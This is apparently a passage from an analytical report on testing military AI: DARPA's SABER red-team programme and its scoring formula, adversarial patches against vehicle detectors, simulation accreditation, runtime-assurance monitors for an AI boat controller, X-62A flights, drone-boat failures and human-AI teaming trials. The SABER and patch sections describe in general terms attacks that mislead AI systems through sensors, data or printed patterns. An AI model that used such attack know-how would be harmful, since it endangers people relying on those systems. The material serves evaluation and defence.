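SABER is meant to build a red team, experts who play the enemy, and have it attack complete systems in the field. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, program manager Nathaniel Bastian said earlier work had focused too heavily on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and development process around it. Under the call for proposals, the red team receives no passwords, model parameters or ready-made back doors in advance. It may break into a sensor or database to mislead the AI, but directly taking over a vehicle's steering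 doesn't count.

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting about a week. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions. The program scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The red team is supposed to raise R by 40 percent during each exercise.

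This formula measures the red team's performance more directly than the vehicle's. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, and T and C are both 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 2.2. If the team later halves the time and cost of the same attack, R rises by 29 percent to 2.9, although the vehicle is no slower. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, Bastian (2025) calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, which is confusing because 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging. A buyer would need P, T and C separately to judge the danger.

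Public information about SABER so far is mainly plans and contracts. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced one for $4 million in May. If the 24-month schedule began around the time of these awards, the first exercise would end in the first half of 2027. Much of the program is classified, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the detailed results may never become public. SABER is limited to finding weaknesses, although the red team will share its findings with the teams that supply the systems.

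European work seems to be at an earlier stage, at least in public. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a German research institute, proposes establishing adversarial testing in 2026–2027 and an open robustness benchmark in 2027–2029.

### Are laboratory attacks practical in battle?

Some people argue that these attacks work only in laboratories, because an attacker in a war rarely has the target's parameters, can't edit the images inside its camera, and has to deal with mud, distance and movement. DARPA's call for proposals partly supports this view. It describes earlier results as an upper bound on how effective attacks might be, and calls it an open question whether attacks would reach that bound in practice.

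The objection is strongest for attacks that require exact control of every pixel, but it also applies in part to patches on distant targets. If a camera shows a seven-metre tank as 70 pixels at 1,000 metres, a one-metre patch is about 10 pixels across at that distance and only three or four at 3,000 metres. That may be too little detail for the pattern to work. Many military vehicles also carry lidar, radar or thermal sensors, which a pattern printed for an ordinary camera may not affect. DARPA told bidders to consider several sensors at once.

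But the side-street test is evidence against dismissing printed patches altogether. The attacker didn't know about the defence, and the printed patch worked about as well as the digital one. But the attacker had favourable conditions, including a fixed camera, an unobstructed patch and the same training images as the defender. An enemy might have similar conditions against a guard camera at a base gate, but not against a fast drone searching a forest.

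Laboratory results may overstate how well a particular adversarial patch would work outdoors, but they can still understate the overall danger. They leave out simple tricks, such as hiding under a cardboard box, and combinations of attacks, such as a cyber intrusion that reveals the model to the people designing the patch. Testers can find out how vulnerable a particular system is only by trying realistic attacks at the ranges and with the sensors it will use.

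### When a red team finds nothing

A red team that fails to deceive a system has shown only that it found no successful attack on that test article with the knowledge and time it had. Testers might report that six people with full access to the model spent ten days trying 35 patches, and that none of the patches reduced detection below 85 percent at ranges of 1 to 3 km in daylight. They would be going well beyond that evidence if they reported that the system is robust to adversarial attack.

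More trials alone don't close this gap. If the system detects the vehicle in 59 out of 59 independent passes, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its detection rate is at least 95 percent, but only for vehicles carrying the patch they used. They have learned almost nothing about patches nobody tried, and an enemy will look for one of those that works.

An unsuccessful attack is stronger evidence of resistance if the team had more help than a real enemy would get, such as the system's full parameters and a month to work rather than public photographs and a weekend. Testers should also confirm that the team's attacks work on an undefended version of the system. If they don't, their failure against the defended system may only show that they were weak.

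Testers can measure the red team's skill by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. If it finds four out of ten, its failure to find others in the real system is weak evidence that none exist. If it finds all ten, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would find at least 74 percent of weaknesses of the kinds they planted.

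## When can simulation stand in for live trials of autonomous vehicles?

A tank detector can be tested on stored photographs, but a vehicle that steers itself is harder to test because each turn changes what it meets next. Testers need surroundings that respond to the vehicle, which they can either simulate in software, a cheap and safe option, or provide on a live range. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.102, lets American testers use simulated results in place of live data that an operational test would otherwise require. They must first show that the simulation is accurate enough for that purpose, normally by comparing it with live data. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of live trials, but testers who have run none have little basis for trusting their simulator.

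### From software to open water

Suppose a navy is buying an uncrewed patrol boat that must cross a busy harbour approach without hitting anything. The supplier first runs the steering software in a simulation where the boat, the sea, the radar and the other traffic are all computer models. By simulating 5,000 crossings a night, testers can find logic faults that they might not meet in years at sea. For example, when ferries approach from both sides, the software may keep switching between manoeuvres until a ferry hits the boat.

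These crossings don't test the software in conditions that the programmers left out, such as spray on the camera. Learned software may also come to rely on something that exists only in the simulator. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, the software received the exact position of the opposing aircraft, which a fighter's own sensors can't provide. Developers can make such reliance less likely by randomly varying the simulated waves, sensor noise and engine power. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook includes an automated version, automatic domain randomization, among its methods.

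In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers set up the boat's real computer, radios and engine controls on a bench and connect them to the simulated sea. This exposes timing faults. For example, the steering software might take 50 milliseconds to reach a decision on the developer's workstation but 400 on the boat's computer once it heats up. At 15 metres per second, the boat would travel six metres during the longer delay and less than one during the shorter. Real hardware runs in real time, so one bench can complete at most 144 ten-minute crossings a day. Because the sea is still simulated, bench tests can't show how the radar copes with real waves or whether salt water gets into a connector.

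A surrogate platform is a different vehicle that carries the same software. The navy could install the steering software on a crewed launch, with a skipper ready to take the wheel, and test it with real waves and radar echoes before the first patrol boat is built. But if the launch can stop in 60 metres and the patrol boat needs 110, a manoeuvre that works on the launch may come too late on the patrol boat.

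The next step combines live equipment with people in simulators and computer-generated forces, which engineers call live, virtual and constructive testing. The real patrol boat could face 30 attacking boats that exist only as tracks in its computer, so nobody is in danger. If engineers insert those tracks directly into the computer, they bypass the radar, so the trial tests how the boat responds to attackers but not whether it would have detected them.

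Combining models creates another source of error. Suppose the boat's radar detects small craft at 8 km in one model, but the attackers stay hidden until 3 km in another. Each model may be reasonable for the sea conditions its programmers had in mind, but combining them gives meaningless results. For this reason, Manual 5000.102 requires a program's simulation working group to check the connections between models.

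Only a fully live trial combines the real software, hull, sensors, operators and weather. It is also the most restricted kind of trial, because no range safety officer will let testers steer an unproven boat toward a passenger ferry. Testers therefore have the least live evidence for the most dangerous situations and can least easily check the simulator there.

### How testers accredit a simulator

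The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), defines the three steps in its title. Verification means checking that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. If the design document for the harbour simulator specifies that the current pushes the boat sideways, testers check that the code does this. Validation means determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world for a particular use. The simulator could follow its design document and still fail validation if the real boat drifts twice as far as the simulated one. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulation is acceptable for that use.

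The instruction requires a detailed statement of the simulation's intended use, including the kind of problem, how people will apply the simulation and what output they want. For the patrol boat, the intended use might be to estimate the share of crossings that software version 3 completes safely in daylight, with waves of up to one metre and no more than six other vessels nearby. Accreditation for that use wouldn't cover night crossings. The record must also identify the simulator version, its data sources, the acceptance criteria and the person or organisation that made the decision.

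Under Manual 5000.102, the service's operational test agency accredits simulations for operational tests, so the supplier can't approve its own. The agency starts by writing an accreditation plan that sets the acceptable uncertainty. A second plan, for verification and validation, lists the measures that testers will compare, the conditions they will vary and the live data they will collect. It must also describe any condition that could matter but that they won't vary. For programs on DOT&E's oversight list, the agency must accredit the simulation before it produces results for the record, unless the director grants a waiver.

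Live and simulated runs have to take place under the same conditions. If the live crossings took place in half-metre waves with three other boats, the simulated crossings must too. The manual also forbids validating a simulation with the data that its developers used to create, fit or train it. The same principle applies when testers withhold images from the developer of a detector.

Live data are often missing for some of the conditions that matter. The manual's preferred approach is for testers to plan the live runs to keep such gaps small. Where a gap remains, they may divide the simulation into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. For example, they could check the hull model in a towing tank and the radar model from a pier. According to DOT&E's earlier guidance on simulation, however, ensuring that the whole combination represents the real system is more important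 than validating every component.

Testers may also extrapolate from physical laws. This is reasonable for the drag on a hull at 15 metres per second when they have measured it at 10 and 12, but no physical law predicts how a learned steering model will behave in waves it has not encountered. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page of answers to testers' questions, says that when direct comparison isn't possible, programs should extrapolate as far as the data allow, quantify the uncertainty and ask experts whether the results look reasonable. Expert review is much weaker evidence than a comparison, since an expert may overlook the same thing as the programmers. Under the manual, missing live data may in some cases rule out accreditation.

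The manual distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, and running more simulations reduces only one of them. If a boat succeeds in 90 percent of 100,000 simulated crossings, the statistical margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. But if the simulated waves are too gentle, the true success rate could be 70 percent, and another million crossings in the same waves would shrink the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

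These rules are new, and some simulators in use may predate them. DOT&E says the rules aren't retroactive and apply to programs that are new or that update their test master plans. The Pentagon's developmental and operational test offices have since jointly issued the *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), which gives guidance on applying the rules.

### Comparing a prediction with live runs

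Suppose the simulator predicts that the patrol boat will complete 90 percent of its crossings without coming within 20 metres of another vessel. Testers then run 20 live crossings in matching conditions, and the boat succeeds in 14. If the true success rate were 90 percent, the probability of 14 or fewer successes would be

P(X ≤ 14) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k), for k from 0 to 14,

which is about 0.011. A result this poor would happen about once in 90 such trials, so the testers should reject the prediction. A trial of only five crossings would have told them almost nothing.

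| Live result | Chance of doing this badly or worse if the true rate is 90% | True rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 41% | 28% to 99% |
| 14 of 20 | 1% | 46% to 88% |
| 18 of 20 | 61% | 68% to 99% |

The last row matches the prediction exactly, but it is also compatible with a true rate of 70 percent. If the testers decide beforehand to reject the simulator when the boat succeeds in 15 or fewer of 20 crossings, they would wrongly reject an accurate simulator about 4 percent of the time. But if the true rate were 80 percent, they would miss the error about 63 percent of the time. They need roughly 70 live crossings to have an 80 percent chance of catching an error of ten percentage points. A report that the live results were consistent with the simulation may therefore mean only that the testers ran too few trials to detect an error.

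Breaking the result down by condition may show where the simulator goes wrong. Suppose the plan called for ten crossings in calm water and ten in choppy water, and the boat succeeded in all ten calm crossings but only four of the choppy ones. If the true success rate in choppy water were 90 percent, four or fewer successes would occur less than once in 6,000 sets of ten crossings, so the engineers have reason to check how the simulator models waves. The simulator might still be usable for calm water, though ten successes out of ten support a claim of only about 74 percent there.

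Measurements usually reveal more about a simulator's accuracy than counts of success and failure. Suppose that in another trial all 20 crossings succeed, but the boat passes other vessels at an average distance of 38 metres, with a standard deviation of 10, when the simulator predicted an average of 50. The standard error of the live average is 10 / √20, or 2.2 metres, so the 12-metre gap is far larger than chance would explain. The simulator overestimates how much room the boat leaves, and in heavier traffic that error could cause a collision.

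After 14 successes in 20 live crossings, the engineers will probably make the simulated waves rougher until the simulator also gives a 70 percent success rate. This is sensible, but the match isn't evidence that the simulator is now right, because they adjusted it to match. The testers need new live crossings to check it, preferably in conditions the engineers didn't use for the adjustment. Manual 5000.102 describes this as a loop in which testers predict a result, test it live and refine the simulation, repeating these steps as the system matures.

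### Letting an unproven controller steer

The patrol boat's software may pass every simulated test and still do something dangerous on its first day at sea. With runtime assurance, testers can let it steer before they know how safe it is. The boat also carries a simple backup controller, which can slow it down and hold its position, and a monitor that switches between the software and the backup. Several times a second, the software generates a command, and the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the boat within its limits after that command. If so, the command goes to the engines. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

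Suppose the limit is the edge of the test area. At 15 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the boat needs 15² / (2 × 1.5), or 75 metres, to stop. A half-second delay before it starts slowing adds 7.5 metres, and the engineers allow another 7.5 for error in the satellite position. If the boat is heading straight for the edge at full speed, the monitor must act at least 90 metres before the edge. This distance doesn't depend on how the new controller sets the course, so the supplier can replace the controller every evening without invalidating the boundary protection, as long as the monitor, the backup, the boat and the connections between them stay the same.

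The monitor needs its own test article, procedure and acceptance threshold. Testers drive the boat towards the boundary at different speeds, with full and empty fuel tanks and with a degraded satellite signal, and measure where it stops. The number of runs depends on the failure rate they want to rule out. A monitor that passes every test in still water could still fail in a current. In the example, a following current of one metre per second would carry the boat about ten metres further while it stops. The allowance for satellite error is only 7.5 metres, so the boat would end up about three metres past the edge even if its position reading were perfect.

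Testers also have to count unnecessary takeovers. If the monitor intervenes in 30 of 100 crossings, the new controller has completed only 70 by itself. A report of no collisions in the 100 crossings would be true of the controller and monitor together, but nobody would know what the controller would have done alone in the 30 where the monitor intervened. The team should report the interventions separately, and the collision result no longer applies if the boats go into service without the monitor.

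The backup action needs testing too. Stopping is safe in an empty test area but can be dangerous in a shipping lane or in the middle of a formation.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft (VISTA) is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft, which makes it an unusually flexible surrogate. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, an upgrade lets AI software fly it and lets it mimic aircraft such as the MQ-20, an uncrewed jet. If engineers have an accurate model of the aircraft they want to imitate, this partly solves the problem of a surrogate handling differently from the real vehicle, as with the surrogate boat that stops faster than the real one.

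DARPA used the X-62A in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the program behind the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the program's first X-62A flights, in early December 2022, when developers loaded their software into the aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California and made several flights over several days. The aircraft flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, so the tests were part live and part simulated. Engineers could switch between ACE's software and that of a separate Air Force project within minutes, and crews flew tests for both within hours of each other.

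Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the program manager, said after these flights that the team had met no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulated results. Public accounts give little detail on how large the differences were or what caused them, and an outsider would need to know both to judge ACE's simulator. Malcolm Cotting, director of research at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defence Connect that the team had used the flight data to improve both the algorithms and the models of the aircraft.

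The X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot in September 2023. According to the Air Force, the software first practised defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could take control, but they never had to, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

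DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the campaign consisted of 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was in the air. The 21 flights therefore tested a series of different systems. Even if they had all tested the same system, 21 independent flights without a takeover would support only the claim that a safety pilot would need to take over on fewer than about 13 percent of flights.

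Officials declined to say how often the software beat the human pilot. Hefron told Defense News (2024) that the purpose was to show the team could "safely test these AI agents" in air combat. The published record supports that claim fairly well, and the aim was sensible for a developmental program. But the record provides almost no evidence on whether the software is a better fighter pilot than a person, because the scores are secret and the software kept changing.

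Flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA. In a later project called Have Remy, the X-62A carried Lockheed Martin software meant to evade missiles. After each flight, engineers replayed the recorded data in simulation, looked for differences between predicted and observed behaviour, and updated the software, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. The article is enthusiastic and warrants some caution. The procedure closely resembles the manual's loop, but if engineers use a flight to correct the simulator, they need a later flight to validate it.

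### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. They have no seat for a safety pilot, so testers must rely on remote operators, automatic limits and empty airspace. In 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril, a young defence company, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to help develop them (Fortune, 2026). The other company chosen was General Atomics, a maker of large drones, whose YFQ-42A prototype first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew that October.

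In August 2025, ground testing of an uncrewed Anduril fighter caught a mechanical problem that damaged its engine before a planned Air Force test flight in California, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A software simulation of the pilot's job, however good, would not reveal that kind of fault.

A first flight mostly shows that an aircraft can take off, remain controllable and land. There is little public evidence on how well the mission software performs, how often remote operators step in, or how closely the flights have matched the simulations. The X-62A results don't provide that evidence, because they come from other versions of software on a crewed aircraft. The Air Force may well have these figures in classified reports.

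### Trials that went wrong

Drone boat failures in 2025 showed faults that arise from the interaction of software, hardware and people. In May, the US Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's control software. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reports that boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them adrift and a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. More than a dozen boats failed, according to Sherwood News. Crews worked overnight and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning, according to the Journal's account as quoted in a critical blog post, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* In a follow-up report, Navy personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

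Anduril replied that it tests constantly, fails often and improves its products as a result. It described the incidents reported in the press as a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Chief executive Brian Schimpf told Semafor that such criticism is "what happens when you disrupt an industry".

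Part of this reply is fair, because developmental tests are supposed to find faults. But the thousands of tests cover many products, so the Navy can't use them to estimate how often a group of Lattice boats stops working. For that, it would need the number of comparable launches and the number that failed. Counting each idle boat as a separate failure would overstate how often the boats fail if one software fault stopped them all, since that would be closer to a single failure affecting a dozen boats.

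A second set of failures involved boats from two rival manufacturers, BlackSea Technologies and Saronic. In a July 2025 test off California, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported that August. The striking boat had just hit a wave at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). In a separate test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

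One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stands behind the safety of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a competitive and iterative approach.

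If the source is right, a simulation of either program by itself would probably have missed the problem. A hardware-in-the-loop bench with both programs, the real radios and deliberately dropped messages would have been more likely to catch it. Human error is harder to include because somebody first has to think of the specific mistake, such as towing a boat whose engine could start.

Stationary boats were a danger in both the May and July trials. Stopping is an obvious backup action for a boat that receives a command it can't use, but the other boats then have to avoid it. A test of one boat alone would record a safe stop and miss this danger. Before testing a stop in a whole formation, testers could check for the danger cheaply in a mixed trial by stopping one real boat and having simulated boats approach it from several directions.

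Three months before the collision, the Navy's drone-boat office had celebrated a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats. The collision doesn't necessarily contradict that result, because a demonstration shows that a system can work under conditions its organisers chose, and a trial with many boats from rival companies introduces others that nobody planned.

Later successes need the same care. Saronic described a trial in which its Corsair boats covered more than 4,500 nautical miles and made over 30 autonomous harbour transits, MarineLink reported. Company operators worked continuously to keep the boats going, so a buyer couldn't judge the boats' autonomy without knowing how often the operators stepped in. In June 2026, a Corsair picked up the two crew members of an American Apache helicopter that had come down near the Strait of Hormuz and carried them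 to where another helicopter could hoist them out, according to gCaptain. No trial fully reproduces the pressure of a real mission like this, but a single mission is limited evidence.

In November 2025, two of Anduril's Altius drones also crashed in separate Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one after nosediving 8,000 feet, according to a Reuters report in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

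### Too few places to test

A program that wants 70 matched live runs needs range space for them. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report for fiscal 2025, concludes that open-air ranges have far too little airspace for the capabilities of American and enemy weapons. DOT&E wants the ranges to work with the Federal Aviation Administration and industry to obtain more airspace and flight corridors.

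According to DOT&E, testers of uncrewed systems also need safe areas where many vehicles can operate together, reserved radio frequencies, and instruments that record the vehicles' effect on the mission. Without such areas, a supplier may test one boat many times and discover the problems of operating in a group only when the Navy launches 30. Testers also need surrogates for enemy drones, updated as the real ones change. For example, the Navy will need accredited surrogates for swarms of aerial and surface drones to test its shipboard lasers in the open air.

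Simulation can't simply make up the shortage, because validated models are scarce too. DOT&E reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated, high-fidelity models of them. Only two threat models validated by the intelligence community were available for operational testing of recent electronic-warfare programs for ships. Instruction 5000.61 makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how simulations represent foreign forces, so a supplier can't rely on its own model alone.

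The office recommends investing in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where testers can connect either software alone or real hardware under operationally representative conditions. It also recommends more investment in open-air battle shaping, which combines live aircraft and ground threats with modelled weapons in real time. It lists autonomous systems among those that the services still need to connect to battle shaping. Funding for such projects isn't secure. One large missile-defence simulation lost its funding in fiscal 2024, although DOT&E still says it is needed.

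CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of environments, friendly forces and enemies. This would save each program from building its own. But a mistake in a shared wave model would distort the results of every boat program that used it, so each program would still need live runs of its own vehicle. CNAS also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns. Testers need to know which components are learned so they can plan how to validate them in simulation.

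The think tank also argues that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when vehicles carry no crew. Looser rules could make live trials quicker, and losing an empty boat on a closed range may be acceptable if the trial reveals a fault. But trials can still endanger people who are not aboard the vehicle, such as the captain of the support boat off California. The rules have to protect the people who tow, launch, repair and recover uncrewed vehicles, who are often closest to a vehicle when its software is least predictable.

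## How is the performance of people working with AI tested?

Many military AI systems only advise a person, who then decides what to do. Testers can measure how often the advice is right, but that doesn't tell them how often the person's decisions will be right. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 90 of 100 radar contacts. A crew that accepts every answer will also get 90 right. A more careful crew might keep 88 of the 90 correct answers and fix 6 of the 10 wrong ones, for a total of 94. A suspicious crew that fixes the same 6 but overrules 18 correct answers would get only 78.

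The crew's accuracy is

A × k + (1 − A) × c,

where A is the tool's accuracy, k is the share of correct advice after which the crew decides correctly, and c is the share of wrong advice after which it decides correctly. Testers can measure A on a bench, but they need people to measure k and c.

### Three groups, one set of scenarios

The basic experiment compares people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Suppose people alone get 80 percent of decisions right, the AI alone gets 90 percent, and people with the AI get 88 percent. If testers left out the AI-alone group, they would see that the AI improved people's decisions by eight percentage points, but not that people using it did slightly worse than the AI by itself. A force may still want people to decide, for legal reasons or because the scenarios left out situations that people handle better, but it would know to examine the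 cases where people overruled the AI's correct answers.

Some researchers compare teams with different proportions of people and AIs. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, describes a comparison of four kinds of team: all human, two people with one AI, one person with two AIs, and all AI.

All the groups should face the same scenarios, but a crew can't play one twice because it will remember the answer. Testers can instead write two sets of scenarios of similar difficulty, X and Y. A quarter of the crews play X without the AI and then Y with it, and another quarter play X with the AI and then Y without it. The other half do the same with X and Y swapped. Practice, fatigue and any difference in difficulty then affect the results with and without the AI about equally.

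Testers also have to decide on the correct answers in advance. This is easy for radar contacts, because the people who build the scenario know what each contact is. There is no single correct plan for an air strike, so experts need to write down beforehand what makes a plan unacceptable, such as too little fuel for the return flight. At least two of them should grade each plan separately, without knowing whether a person or the AI wrote it. If the AI's plans have a recognisable layout, someone should put them all into the same format as the other plans before grading.

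### Measuring decisions, workload and trust

The share of correct decisions is the main measure, but some mistakes matter more than others, so testers should report missed targets separately from attacks on the wrong targets. They should time the whole decision, including how long people spend checking and correcting the AI's output. They can measure workload with a questionnaire or by giving the crew a simple second task, such as answering radio calls. Slower answers suggest the main task is taking up more attention. The Department of Defense's AI manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. Another measure in the manual uses "workload" to mean the amount of work the system can handle, so a test plan should define the word.

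To measure reliance, testers record separately how often the crew follows correct advice and how often it rejects wrong advice. A single figure, such as the crew following 90 percent of all advice, doesn't show whether the 10 percent it rejected was wrong. To measure recovery, testers can switch the tool off mid-scenario and time how long the crew takes to return to its unaided accuracy. They can also observe how the crew reacts after the tool makes an obvious mistake, since some crews may check its next few answers more carefully and others may ignore it for the rest of the day.

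Many tests ask people how much they trust the AI, but their answers may not match what they do. An operator who rates their trust in the tool at six out of seven may still check every recommendation, and a sceptical operator may approve them all when the queue gets long. Behaviour is sometimes clearer evidence than a questionnaire. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions an older DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off his AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. More trust isn't always better, because it should depend on how accurate the tool is in each situation.

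American testers have few settled procedures for measuring how well people perform when working with AI. In its September 2025 autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense describes its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook also doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as software that only recommends targets or plans.

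### Planting known mistakes

A good tool makes few mistakes, so an ordinary trial gives testers few chances to measure c. In a seeded-error test, testers add mistakes deliberately. They might replace 40 of the tool's correct recommendations with wrong ones that look the same on the screen, then count how many the operators catch. The operators must have enough information to spot each mistake, or their catches will depend on luck. Testers must also count how many correct recommendations the operators reject, just as they count a detector's false alarms.

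The planted mistakes should cover two kinds of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. To test for errors of omission, testers suppress the alarm for a real target and see whether anyone notices the target.

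Choosing how often to plant mistakes is hard. If one recommendation in five is wrong, operators soon learn to be suspicious, and the test will overstate how many mistakes they would catch in service. If only one in 50 is wrong, operators have to work through 2,000 recommendations to meet 40 mistakes. At a minute each, that takes 33 hours, compared with a little over three when one in five is wrong. Even with 40 mistakes, a crew that catches 34 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 70 to 94 percent.

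The error rate matters because accurate tools can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better model can therefore lead to slightly worse decisions. Suppose the crew decides correctly 98 percent of the time when the tool is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the tool is 90 percent accurate, the crew gets 94.2 percent of decisions right. If a new version is 95 percent accurate but the crew now corrects only 10 percent of its mistakes, the crew's accuracy falls to 93.6 percent.

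Testers need a large trial to detect even much bigger changes than this. To tell 80 percent from 90 percent, they need about 200 independent decisions in each group. Decisions by the same crew are correlated, so more are needed. If each crew makes 20 decisions with a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 580 decisions, or 29 crews. Testing each crew both with and without the AI can reduce the number needed, because differences in skill between crews then matter less.

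### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Small teams of programmers, mostly from companies, built AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The table gives the main published results.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
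| DASH-1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Crews decided seven times faster with the tools | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2, July | Choose a weapon for each target | Tools answered in under 10 seconds | Software error rates similar to people's |
| DASH-3, September | Produce a full course of action | Tools took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

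In DASH-1, crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software, according to the official account *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Because the order was fixed, the crews had already practised when they first used the software. Practice is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed, but it could easily hide a small loss of accuracy or make accuracy appear slightly better with the software.

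The tools also changed during the experiments. At DASH-2, developers often sat beside the battle managers during the 45-minute simulations and used their comments to improve the software, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. This is a good way to build a prototype, but crews in the field wouldn't have developers beside them.

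Officials described the quality of the DASH-2 plans differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and said that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of a tool's recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the experiment, told reporters that the tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He gave The War Zone the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud.

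Both accounts could be right, because software can match people and still produce many bad plans if people do. The official account doesn't give the human error rate, so outsiders can't tell how good a result "on par" was. The mistake in Claude's example would be useful to plant in a later test, since the plan looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't check the weather.

The number of suggestions is also hard to interpret. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and a person would need five hours to check all 300 for one problem at a minute each. But the tools ranked their suggestions, so the validity of the top few matters much more to a crew than the average.

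The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment compared AI tools with human planners. The service graded the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, doesn't name the graders or say whether they knew which plans came from machines. If they did know, they could have favored those plans, since the Air Force wants such tools.

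The comparison also favoured the software in other ways. It set the best tool's 97 percent against a typical human performance of 48 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators beyond their normal training. Participants had an hour to solve problems involving several military services, using unfamiliar, unclassified data. One participant had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. If a military staff had to do this before every operation, the preparation time would have to be added to the tool's time.

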